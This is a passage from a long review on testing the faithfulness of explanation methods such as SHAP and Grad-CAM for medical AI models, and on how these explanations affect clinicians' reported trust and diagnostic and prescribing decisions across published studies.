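| Mean absolute SHAP value, trained model | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Permutation importance, true formula | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, trained model | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0 |

The permutation importances are the expected rise in squared error on new patients. SHAP correctly credits the record number because the model uses it, although the formula does not. Someone who compared the model's SHAP values with the formula would mistake the model's error for an error in SHAP.

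The remedy is to first give the explanation software the formula itself, as if it were the model. Any error then comes from the method, its settings or the code. Errors that appear only with the trained model may come from its training. It makes sense to include an interaction and two strongly correlated inputs in the formula, because a method that explains a simpler formula correctly may still explain those poorly.

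### Repeat with new seeds, altered inputs and retrained models

Repetition measures stability, and what a change means depends on what the analyst varied.

Rerunning a method such as KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad or permutation importance with a new random seed, on the same model and patient data, changes only the sampling. If the top three inputs change from run to run, the method needs more samples. Grad-CAM involves no sampling, so it passes this test regardless of how good its explanations are.

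Next, the analyst alters the input by a clinically meaningless amount, such as faint noise on an image or a change in lactate within the laboratory's measurement error. The analyst also records the prediction, because the explanation should change if the prediction does. In *When Explanations Lie*, faint noise left the predicted class of one radiograph unchanged. The maps from before and after the noise had a correlation of 0.74 for the plain gradient and 0.86 for integrated gradients. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* applied a measure called prediction-saliency correlation to small changes of this kind. It used 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain MRI images, and its models included a vendor's research prototype.

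Of the repeat tests, retraining the model gives the results that are hardest to interpret. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the averages ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, a method that scores whole regions with integrated gradients. When they compared maps from two types of network, XRAI still scored highest, at 0.49.

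But XRAI failed the weight-randomisation test for both diseases, so its maps may be repeatable partly because they depend more on the image than on the network. A low repeatability score is also ambiguous, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ. Elangovan and Ting found that stability rankings of networks also depend on the saliency method.

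To separate these causes, the analyst can run the deletion test on each retrained network. If each network's score falls when the analyst covers the region highlighted in its own map, but not the region highlighted in the other's, the networks probably use different evidence. For tabular data, the same comparison works with each model's top-ranked variables.

### Repeat on another hospital's data

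An explanation method that passes at one hospital can fail at another with different scanners and patients. The analyst keeps the model fixed, repeats the deletion and noise tests on the new hospital's data, and measures the model's accuracy there. If accuracy drops and the saliency maps move to the edges of the images, the model may have learned a shortcut, as the COVID-19 networks did. The comparison won't reveal a shortcut based on a marker that both hospitals use.

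Importance scores can differ between hospitals even when the model works equally well at both. SHAP values shift if each hospital uses its own patients as the baseline, so the analyst should use one baseline for both. Permutation importance depends on how much a variable varies. In a linear model, if lactate has the same relation to the outcome at both hospitals but half the variance at the second, its importance measured by squared error is also half as large there. A lower rank at the second hospital may therefore reflect less variation in lactate among its patients.

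### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

Many early evaluations in medical imaging asked whether saliency maps landed where a radiologist would point. Jin and colleagues criticize this focus on plausibility.

Arun and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of pneumothorax and boxes around pneumonia. They treated each map as a pixel-by-pixel classifier and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

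| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier patients' outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average outline is the same for every patient, yet it beat seven of the eight methods at locating pneumonia. Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating findings.

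In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published what Elangovan and Ting call the first human benchmark for saliency maps of chest radiographs. They tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to measure human agreement with the reference. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the second group's, and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the second group's.

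More recent maps have also performed poorly. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

Poor overlap can have three causes. The model may be using something outside the outline, such as a chest drain, in which case a faithful map should miss the outline. The method may be misplacing or blurring the evidence. Or the test itself may be at fault, because radiologists disagree about where a hazy opacity ends, and coarse maps of small findings get low overlap scores. If a nodule covers 1 square centimetre and Grad-CAM highlights the single 2.5 cm cell that contains it, the IoU is only 0.16, even though no other cell would be a better match.

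To narrow down the cause, the analyst can replace the outlined area with normal-looking tissue and rerun the model. If the score drops sharply but the map highlights a different area, the saliency method is probably wrong. If the score hardly changes, the model may not need the outlined area, or it may be able to use other evidence instead. Without such a test, overlap between the map and the outline measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

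### A test record for an invented model

Lago and colleagues developed a scorecard that describes a device's explanations and how they performed. The record below is a simpler, entirely invented example for Grad-CAM maps from a network that detects pneumothorax. In this example, the hospital fixed every rule before running the tests, and it trained separate networks of the same design for the tests with planted squares and shuffled labels.

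| Test | Rule for a pass | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Rank correlation with the original maps below 0.20 | 0.08 | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | Rank correlation below 0.20 | 0.13 | Pass |
| Deletion of the top 10% | Probability falls at least 0.10 more than with random areas | 0.31 against 0.09 | Pass |
| Planted 5 cm square | At least 80% of maps peak on it | 91% | Pass |
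| Planted 1 cm square | At least 80% of maps peak on it | 12% | Fail |
| Faint noise, prediction unchanged | Average IoU of at least 0.70 | 0.82 | Pass |
| Five retrained networks | Average IoU of at least 0.60 | 0.45 | Fail |
| Deletion at a second hospital | Probability falls at least 0.10 more than with random areas | 0.12 against 0.08 | Fail |
| Overlap with radiologists' outlines | None, reported only | IoU 0.22 | Not judged |

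The hospital ran the deletion test on each retrained network. Covering the area highlighted in a network's own map lowered that network's score much more than covering the areas highlighted in the other networks' maps, so the networks probably rely on different evidence. The hospital therefore decided to repeat the tests after every model update.

It approved the maps only for auditing its own radiographs for large artefacts. Auditors would use occlusion with small patches to look for small marks. The second hospital could not use the maps until someone found out why the deletion test had failed there. That investigation would start with the network's output for a blank image from that hospital's scanner.

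## Whether explanations raise the trust clinicians report

How well an explanation does on tests against the model doesn't determine whether it impresses clinicians. In most studies, clinicians report fairly high trust in models that come with explanations. It is much less clear how much of that trust the explanations cause, because most of the studies are small and many have no comparison group.

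### How researchers measure trust

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, with or without explanations. Only 57 measured trust, some in more than one way. Forty-one asked clinicians for ratings, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the model. Six checked whether trust matched the model's correctness.

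In a questionnaire such as Trust in Automation, people rate their agreement with several statements about a system, and their answers are combined into a score that depends less on the wording of any one statement. Other questionnaires follow the technology acceptance model and measure whether people find a system useful and intend to use it, which overlaps with trust but isn't the same. A single rating from 1 to 5 is quicker, but each clinician has to decide what "trust" means. Interviews are the best way to learn people's reasons, but they don't measure the size of an effect well.

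Studies measure trust in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke (2024) found ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust, with scales of five, six, seven and ten points. One of them, by Cabitza and colleagues, used 13 radiologists' confidence in their readings as a stand-in for trust. But a radiologist's confidence can change without her opinion of the model changing. It can rise because the model agreed with her, or fall because the model made her look again. Another study did not clearly report its trust measure or how many clinicians took part.

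Rosenbacke also distinguishes trust based on a judgement of the system's clarity and competence from trust based on feelings and past experience. All ten studies measured the first kind, but only two also considered the second. That could matter because a doctor who already likes or dislikes a system may skip its explanations.

### What a study needs to compare

Suppose 20 doctors use a model with heat maps and rate their trust at 4.1 out of 5 on average. If a similar group that sees the same predictions without maps averages 3.4, the maps probably raised trust. If that group also averages 4.1, the maps probably made no difference, and if it averages 4.4, they probably lowered trust. A study without the second group would report 4.1 in all three cases. A comparison with doctors who have no AI, as in the Prescience study, doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, because it also includes the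 effect of the predictions.

Asking clinicians whether explanations raised their trust is also not enough to show that they did. In a survey of pathologists by Evans and colleagues, which Rosenbacke describes, 70% said the explanations raised their trust and about 10% disagreed. The pathologists had to guess how much they would have trusted a version without explanations. Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered a model's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. The same pattern could also appear if physicians who like a tool rate everything about it highly.

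According to Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Hur and colleagues used a better design. They showed 63 clinicians three versions of the output of a model that predicts how much blood a patient will need in chest surgery: the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with both a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. Trust was significantly higher with the third version than with either of the others. The second and third versions differed only in the clinical explanation, so the increase in trust between them came from that explanation, and the finding doesn't show that a SHAP plot alone raises trust. Because the clinicians saw all three versions, they may also have guessed which one the researchers expected to do best.

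Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another kind of heat map. The counterfactuals produced the most trust, but no group saw the model without an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the three produced more trust than no explanation.

### The review of 51 imaging studies

The largest count comes from Ud Din and colleagues' May 2026 review of 51 imaging studies. The table gives the results of studies that used a dedicated measure, such as a questionnaire or a test of accuracy.

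| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference among explanations | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations raised clinicians' reported trust in 24 of 33 studies (73%). Six studies tested whether explanations improved safety by reducing automation bias, and only two found a benefit. Both used explanations designed specifically to make clinicians weigh alternatives.

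The two rows mostly describe different studies, so they don't establish that explanations raise trust without making care safer. According to the review's lists, only two of the 33 studies that measured trust also tested safety. The review therefore can't show whether the explanations that raised trust also led clinicians to accept more errors.

The 24 positive results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The review counts ratings of how plausible an explanation is among its measures of trust. At least 20 of the 51 studies had no formal comparison, so some "increases" may just be high ratings. For example, Karagoz and colleagues surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust, but this kind of survey can't show how they would have rated the model without explanations.

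Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 evaluators and a range of 1 to 118. The 118 evaluators in the largest study, by Mertes and colleagues, were not medical experts, although the review set out to cover clinicians. They made up about one in seven of the 861 participants.

Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. These add up to 52, although the review includes 51 studies. The counts of study designs also add up to 52, so they probably counted one study twice. The high-risk share is about 60% either way. The rating partly reflects sample size, because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

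Six of the 33 studies that measured trust are in the low-risk group. Two of these six, the study by Mertes and colleagues and the survey by Karagoz and colleagues, don't isolate the effect of having an explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues compared a breast cancer model's output alone with versions that added increasing amounts of explanation. The 28 clinicians in their study found the more detailed versions harder to understand and did not trust them significantly more. One study of that size can't rule out a modest effect, but it is better evidence than a larger survey without a comparison.

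### How the three reviews compare

Rosenbacke and Gambetti and colleagues cover models that use tabular data as well as images.

| | Ud Din and colleagues | Rosenbacke | Gambetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies behind the count | 33 of 51 | 10 | 31 |
| What they counted | Effect on trust | Effect on trust | Clinicians' overall attitude |
| Positive | 24 (73%) | 5 (50%) | 20 (65%) |
| Mixed or neutral | 7 | 2 | 11 |
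| No effect or inconclusive | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Participants per study | Median 10 | 2 to 295 where reported | Median about 16 |

All three reviews report positive results in at least half of their studies and almost no negative ones. Rosenbacke's review is the least favourable, but it covers only ten studies, too few to make much of the difference. Its search ended in March 2023, and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. In one of the ten, Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without explanatory annotations, and the annotations had little or no effect on trust. Another included only two physicians and reached no conclusion about trust.

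Gambetti and colleagues found no negative results in their survey, partly because they counted a study as negative only if clinicians saw the explanations as a clear barrier to their work. Rainey and colleagues tested a model on 12 radiographers, who preferred a simple yes-or-no answer over a Grad-CAM map because the maps often led to disagreement. Gambetti and colleagues classed that study as neutral.

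The three positive counts add up to 49 out of 74, but this total counts some studies twice. Judging by authors and dates, Kumar and colleagues' 2021 study of brain tumours is in both Rosenbacke's review and Ud Din and colleagues' review. Famiglini and colleagues' 2024 study of spinal fractures is in both Ud Din and colleagues' review and Gambetti and colleagues' review, and a 2025 study by Cabitza and colleagues may be too. The three reviews therefore cover 89 or 90 different studies, not 92.

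Double counting barely changes the totals, but disagreement over how to classify a study's results is a bigger problem. For the study by Famiglini and colleagues, Ud Din and colleagues classify the effect on trust as mixed, because it depended on how finely the heat maps divided the image, while Gambetti and colleagues classify it as positive. Other reviewers could easily have arrived at a figure other than 73% or 65%.

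### Prostate scans and misplaced heat maps

Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that reported lower trust. In that study, Gulum and colleagues showed ten radiologists the results of attribution methods for a model that detects lesions on prostate MRI. Ud Din and colleagues counted nine methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP. The radiologists reported low trust, found the maps hard to interpret and saw no clinical use for them. They complained mainly that the maps highlighted the wrong places.

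The maps may have missed the lesions because they faithfully showed that the model was using irrelevant tissue, in which case the radiologists were right to trust it less. It's also possible that the model was using the lesions but the methods misplaced the evidence, making a sound model seem unreliable. A trust questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, but covering the lesion and rerunning the model would help.

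Hamm and colleagues got a better response, for both understanding and trust, from seven radiologists on prostate MRI, using interactive explanations based on clinical concepts instead of heat maps alone. Ud Din and colleagues take the contrast between the two studies as evidence that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That may be true, but the studies also differed in design, so we can't attribute the difference in trust to the explanations alone.

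### What raises or lowers reported trust

Clinicians tend to report more trust when an explanation is short, clear and relevant to their work. In a study by Naiseh and colleagues, described by Rosenbacke, 41 practitioners used explanations of chemotherapy recommendations. The practitioners found similar cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other kinds. They skipped long or repetitive explanations, and several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because it took so much effort to understand. In a diabetes study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, practitioners found SHAP explanations informative but too complex, and preferred bar charts that compared the patient with others.

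It also matters whether an explanation fits clinical reasoning. Kumar and colleagues (a different group from the brain tumour study) asked physicians to rank the most important signs of sepsis before showing them a LIME explanation. The explanation matched at least two choices for 69% of the physicians, and 78% were satisfied, but inconsistencies in LIME limited their trust. Bienefeld and colleagues worked with 112 clinicians and developers on a model for patients who had bled around the brain. The developers cared most about making the model interpretable, while the clinicians wanted its output to be clinically plausible. A clinician's trust may therefore depend on how plausible an explanation is, even when the explanation isn't faithful to the model.

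Expertise does not have a consistent effect on how clinicians respond to explanations. Gambetti and colleagues describe a heart-rhythm study in which attribution methods were especially useful to less experienced clinicians. Cabitza and colleagues showed clinicians evidence for competing diagnoses, and those with less experience found the explanations more demanding. These results are compatible if beginners benefit from being shown where to look but struggle to weigh conflicting evidence.

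People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Wysocki and colleagues tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, including saliency maps. The ophthalmologists' comprehension varied significantly between the outputs, and they often overestimated it. A doctor who misreads a map may sincerely report that it increased her trust. To detect this, researchers would need to ask whether the map was clear and also ask a factual question about it, such as whether a blank area counted against the diagnosis.

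Trust also changes as clinicians see the model succeed or fail. Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust dropped sharply after clinicians saw errors, even though the model was performing as well as expected. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in a doctor's first ten cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A short study that shows only correct predictions may therefore measure a level of trust that won't last.

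### Five psychologists and a screening model

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) look more closely at how these causes combine. They interviewed five psychologists from the nine-person screening team of an online clinic in Denmark. Each tried the model on invented patients during an interview of up to an hour. The model uses questionnaires and background information to predict which of four disorders a patient needs treatment for: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

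The screen showed a range of probabilities for each treatment, so the psychologists could see when the model was unsure. One said that if the ranges overlapped too much, the team would need to review the case. The screen also listed reasons for and against each prediction, using scores from depression and anxiety questionnaires that the psychologists already knew. These reasons helped with a patient who had a specific phobia but low scores on the usual questionnaires. They included his answer that he had a phobia, which several psychologists had missed. The psychologists could check that answer in the record, so in this case they had good reason to trust the prediction more.

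Other reasons for trust were weaker. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and added that both of them might be wrong. The model had learned to predict the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists chose, so agreement was likely and is weak evidence that the treatment was right for the patient.

Their trust also had limits. The model didn't use what patients wrote in their own words, which the psychologists considered essential, and they wanted assurance that it would take suicide risk into account. They were willing to use it to send clear cases to an interview, but not to reject patients or make diagnoses. They also wanted evidence of its accuracy, which the interviewers had not given them.

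Four of the five people interviewed had experimented with generative AI in their private lives, and a more sceptical group might have reacted differently. All five saw the explanations, so the interviews can't show how much trust the explanations added. The interviews are more useful for learning what information clinicians look for before they rely on a model.

### Is reported trust worth raising?

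The best argument for raising trust is that a tool helps nobody if it isn't used. Suppose a model could catch 20 fractures that doctors miss in every 1,000 radiographs. If the doctors distrust it and look at its output for only 50 of those radiographs, they can expect to catch only one of the 20. Tun, Rahman and colleagues warn in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* that health workers who don't trust a system enough may disregard its recommendations. Clinicians usually remain responsible for the decision, so it is reasonable for them to want grounds for trusting the model before using it.

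Asking clinicians about trust also takes little effort, and low ratings can reveal a problem before a hospital installs the tool. The prostate radiologists made a specific complaint that developers could investigate.

Explanations are only one way to earn trust. In 27 studies, Tun and colleagues identified eight themes that influence trust, including transparency, training, ease of use, reliable performance and validation in different clinical settings. If clinicians distrust a model because it raises too many false alarms, reducing false alarms would do more good than adding a heat map.

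Reported trust is seriously flawed as a target because it can rise without the model improving. Tun and colleagues note that trust is valuable only when the system is reliable. A developer who wants higher ratings could train the network to produce more plausible maps, but the brain tumour experiment by Akter and colleagues suggests that these need not be more faithful. Ratings could also fall for a good reason, such as when a map shows that the model relies on a shortcut.

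Nobody has established how much clinicians should trust these predictions, either, and Rosenbacke points out that none of the ten studies tried to. The right amount should depend on the case, since a clinician ought to trust a correct prediction more than a wrong one. An average trust rating hides that difference.

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. With one explanation, a doctor rates her trust in each prediction at 4.5 out of 5. With another, she gives 5 to each correct prediction and 2 to each wrong one, for an average of 4.4. The first explanation has the higher average but doesn't help her find the 20 errors. A study could show that the second explanation is better only if it included wrong predictions and reported their ratings separately. Strong and colleagues recommend measuring trust ratings alongside what clinicians do and whether the model was correct.

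## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

As with trust, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the model's output to measure what an explanation adds to clinicians' decisions. They also need to score cases where the model is right separately from cases where it is wrong, because an explanation that only makes clinicians follow the model more often will improve their decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

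Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. Adding an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by G points when the model is right and lowers it by L points when the model is wrong. The overall change is

aG − (1 − a)L

If G is 5 and L is 20, the explanation adds 2.5 points when the model is right 90% of the time but subtracts 1.25 points when it is right 75% of the time. The same explanation could therefore help at one hospital and do harm at another where the model is less accurate.

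### Heat maps on photographs of skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports two experiments that make both comparisons. In the first, 623 lay people each tried to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 12 photographs. The model classified ten of the 12 correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays: the prediction with the model's confidence, a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

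With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the heat map added 0.9 points when the model was right and subtracted 0.7 points when it was wrong. Both differences could easily be chance. The 95% intervals for the overall gains overlap almost completely, at 2.3 to 7.3 points for the prediction alone and 2.8 to 8.1 with the heat map.

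The written explanation had a larger effect, adding 4.8 points to the prediction's benefit when the model was right and 6.5 points to its harm when the model was wrong. By the formula above, accuracy is higher with the text than with the prediction alone if the model is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming the two effects stay the same. But this counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. The model raised accuracy on ordinary moles by 11 points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas, so it mainly prevented false alarms.

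The text also differed from the heat map as an explanation, because GPT-4V was giving reasons for a diagnosis that a different model had made. GPT-4V could describe why a mole might be a melanoma, but it had no information about what the other model had based its diagnosis on.

### Why the doctors seemed to resist errors

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, with no patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The model was right about 79% of the time. Its advice raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 points, from 11.5% to about 33%.

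The prediction alone produced the largest gain, 25.8 points, and the written explanation the smallest, 17.7, with Grad-CAM and similar images in between. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanations reduced the doctors' gains, because the 95% interval for the difference between the text and the prediction alone runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

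Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall. A simpler explanation for much of the result could be that the doctors' first diagnosis, made before they saw any advice, was wrong for almost nine in ten photographs. A doctor who is already wrong can't lose accuracy by switching to the model's wrong answer. The lay people started at 69.7% accuracy on their easier task, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

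Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who deferred to the model more than the doctors did. But the researchers classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the model was right. Someone who couldn't diagnose the two or three photographs that the model got wrong would fall into that group even without deferring to the model. Automation bias would be clearer if a doctor gave the correct diagnosis, then abandoned it after seeing the model's wrong one.

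The doctors' confidence rose significantly only with the Grad-CAM heat map (by 2.8 points) and the written explanation (by 3.5), but there was no evidence that the heat map made them more accurate than the prediction alone did. The one benefit of the written explanation was that doctors who read it could better tell when they were right. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model.

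### Heat maps on scans and radiographs

Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. If every surgeon read all 25 scans, the prediction added an average of 1.3 correct readings per surgeon, and the map added another 0.2.

Those percentages cover right and wrong predictions together, so a small average change could combine a larger gain with a larger loss. For example, if the model was right on 90% of scans, a map that raised accuracy by 2 points when the model was right and lowered it by 10 points when the model was wrong would also raise overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

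In an earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong predictions. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest radiographs and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a sound model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased model highlighted irrelevant features such as bone.

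| Change from 73.0% unaided accuracy | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost by seeing the biased model's predictions, although the maps should have revealed the bias. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than if they had never seen the model's predictions.

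*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in 220 physicians reading chest radiographs with AI advice. One kind marked the relevant part of the radiograph, and the other compared the radiograph with typical examples. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked radiographs were about 93% accurate, compared with 85% for those who saw the examples. When it was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time. All the physicians saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than none.

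### Feature importance and drug doses

The best evidence on feature importance comes from intensive care. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose, for each of 16 patients with sepsis, a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors prescribed under four conditions, with different patients in each: no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, a dose from a model called the AI Clinician, or the model's dose with a simple display of feature importance.

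The researchers then measured how far the doses for each patient moved, in either direction, from those of doctors who had no advice.

| Advice | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Model's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| Model's dose and feature importance | 85 | 0.05 |

The model's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The recommended dose alone may already have persuaded everyone who was willing to change their mind, or the explanation may have been too basic. Some doctors also commented that the variables listed in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible.

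The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. Usefulness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for observing what doctors prescribe.

Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment measures influence but not whether the prescriptions got better. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, a paper from 2024, describes two studies of British general practitioners that partly get around this by using clinical guidelines as a standard. Kostopoulou and colleagues showed the practitioners a patient's cancer risk, calculated by the QCancer algorithm. The practitioners changed their inclination to refer the patient 26% of the time and their decision 3% of the time, and the changed decisions fitted the guidelines better. In a follow-up study by Pálfi and colleagues, a chart of the weight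 of each risk factor did not make the practitioners trust the algorithm more or follow it more often.

### Accepting more advice and deciding better

SHAP plots have had a more favourable result, but only for acceptance. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) is the study by Hur and colleagues in which trust was highest when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP plot. Its 63 surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order before an operation, first on their own and then after seeing the model's advice. The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

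weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means the clinician adopted its number.

| Average weight of advice | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and a clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Senior doctors were the least willing to follow a number given without an explanation, but with the clinical explanation they were as willing as the residents. Giving the advice more weight improves a decision only if the advice is better than the doctor's first choice, so this change may not be a success, though a developer would probably call it one.

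Suppose a surgeon first orders 2 units of blood and the model recommends 6. With a weight of advice of 0.51, she ends up ordering about 4 units, and with 0.73, about 5. If the patient turns out to need 6, the clinical explanation moved her closer to the right amount, but if he needs 2, it moved her further away. The weight of advice is the same in both cases, so a rise from 0.51 to 0.73 doesn't show whether her decisions improved or she just followed the model more.

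One way to separate them is to include advice that experts have judged unsafe beforehand. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), doctors assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. They received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations, and other doctors in a pilot test had agreed with 93% of those labels. The participants looked at unsafe recommendations significantly more than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed a problem. But they did not look more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. They apparently checked the dose against their own judgement of the patient and relied little on the explanations.

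The advice itself still influenced doctors' decisions in simulations of this kind. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescription after seeing the AI's recommendation in 105 of 228 trials. Doctors whose first doses were further from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

### Examples instead of heat maps

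Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model whose explanations compare parts of a new image with parts of its training images. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages.

| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
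| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Average weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction clearly reduced the error. Only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant between the second column and the third. Trust in the model didn't change significantly, and if anything it fell. The explanations always came in the last stage, so practice could also account for some of the improvement.

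Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when a clinician follows a model whose estimate is closer to the truth than her own first estimate, or doesn't follow one whose estimate is further away. This definition suits tasks where an answer can be off by a few days or by many, and it scores the decision to rely on the model rather than the result of that decision. By this measure, the clinicians' most common mistake was ignoring the model when its estimate was better than theirs. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so copying it every time would have given a lower average error than any of the three in the table.

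Individual participants also varied widely around these averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time at both stages. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve and the others tended to get worse, so these clinicians had some sense of whether explanations helped them, unlike the doctors in the intensive-care study. But participants gave their opinions after the task, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

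### Reasons written by a language model

The most positive recent result concerns written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a brief history and at least one scan.

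Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures on how often the radiologists followed the advice give little support for this.

| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
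|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
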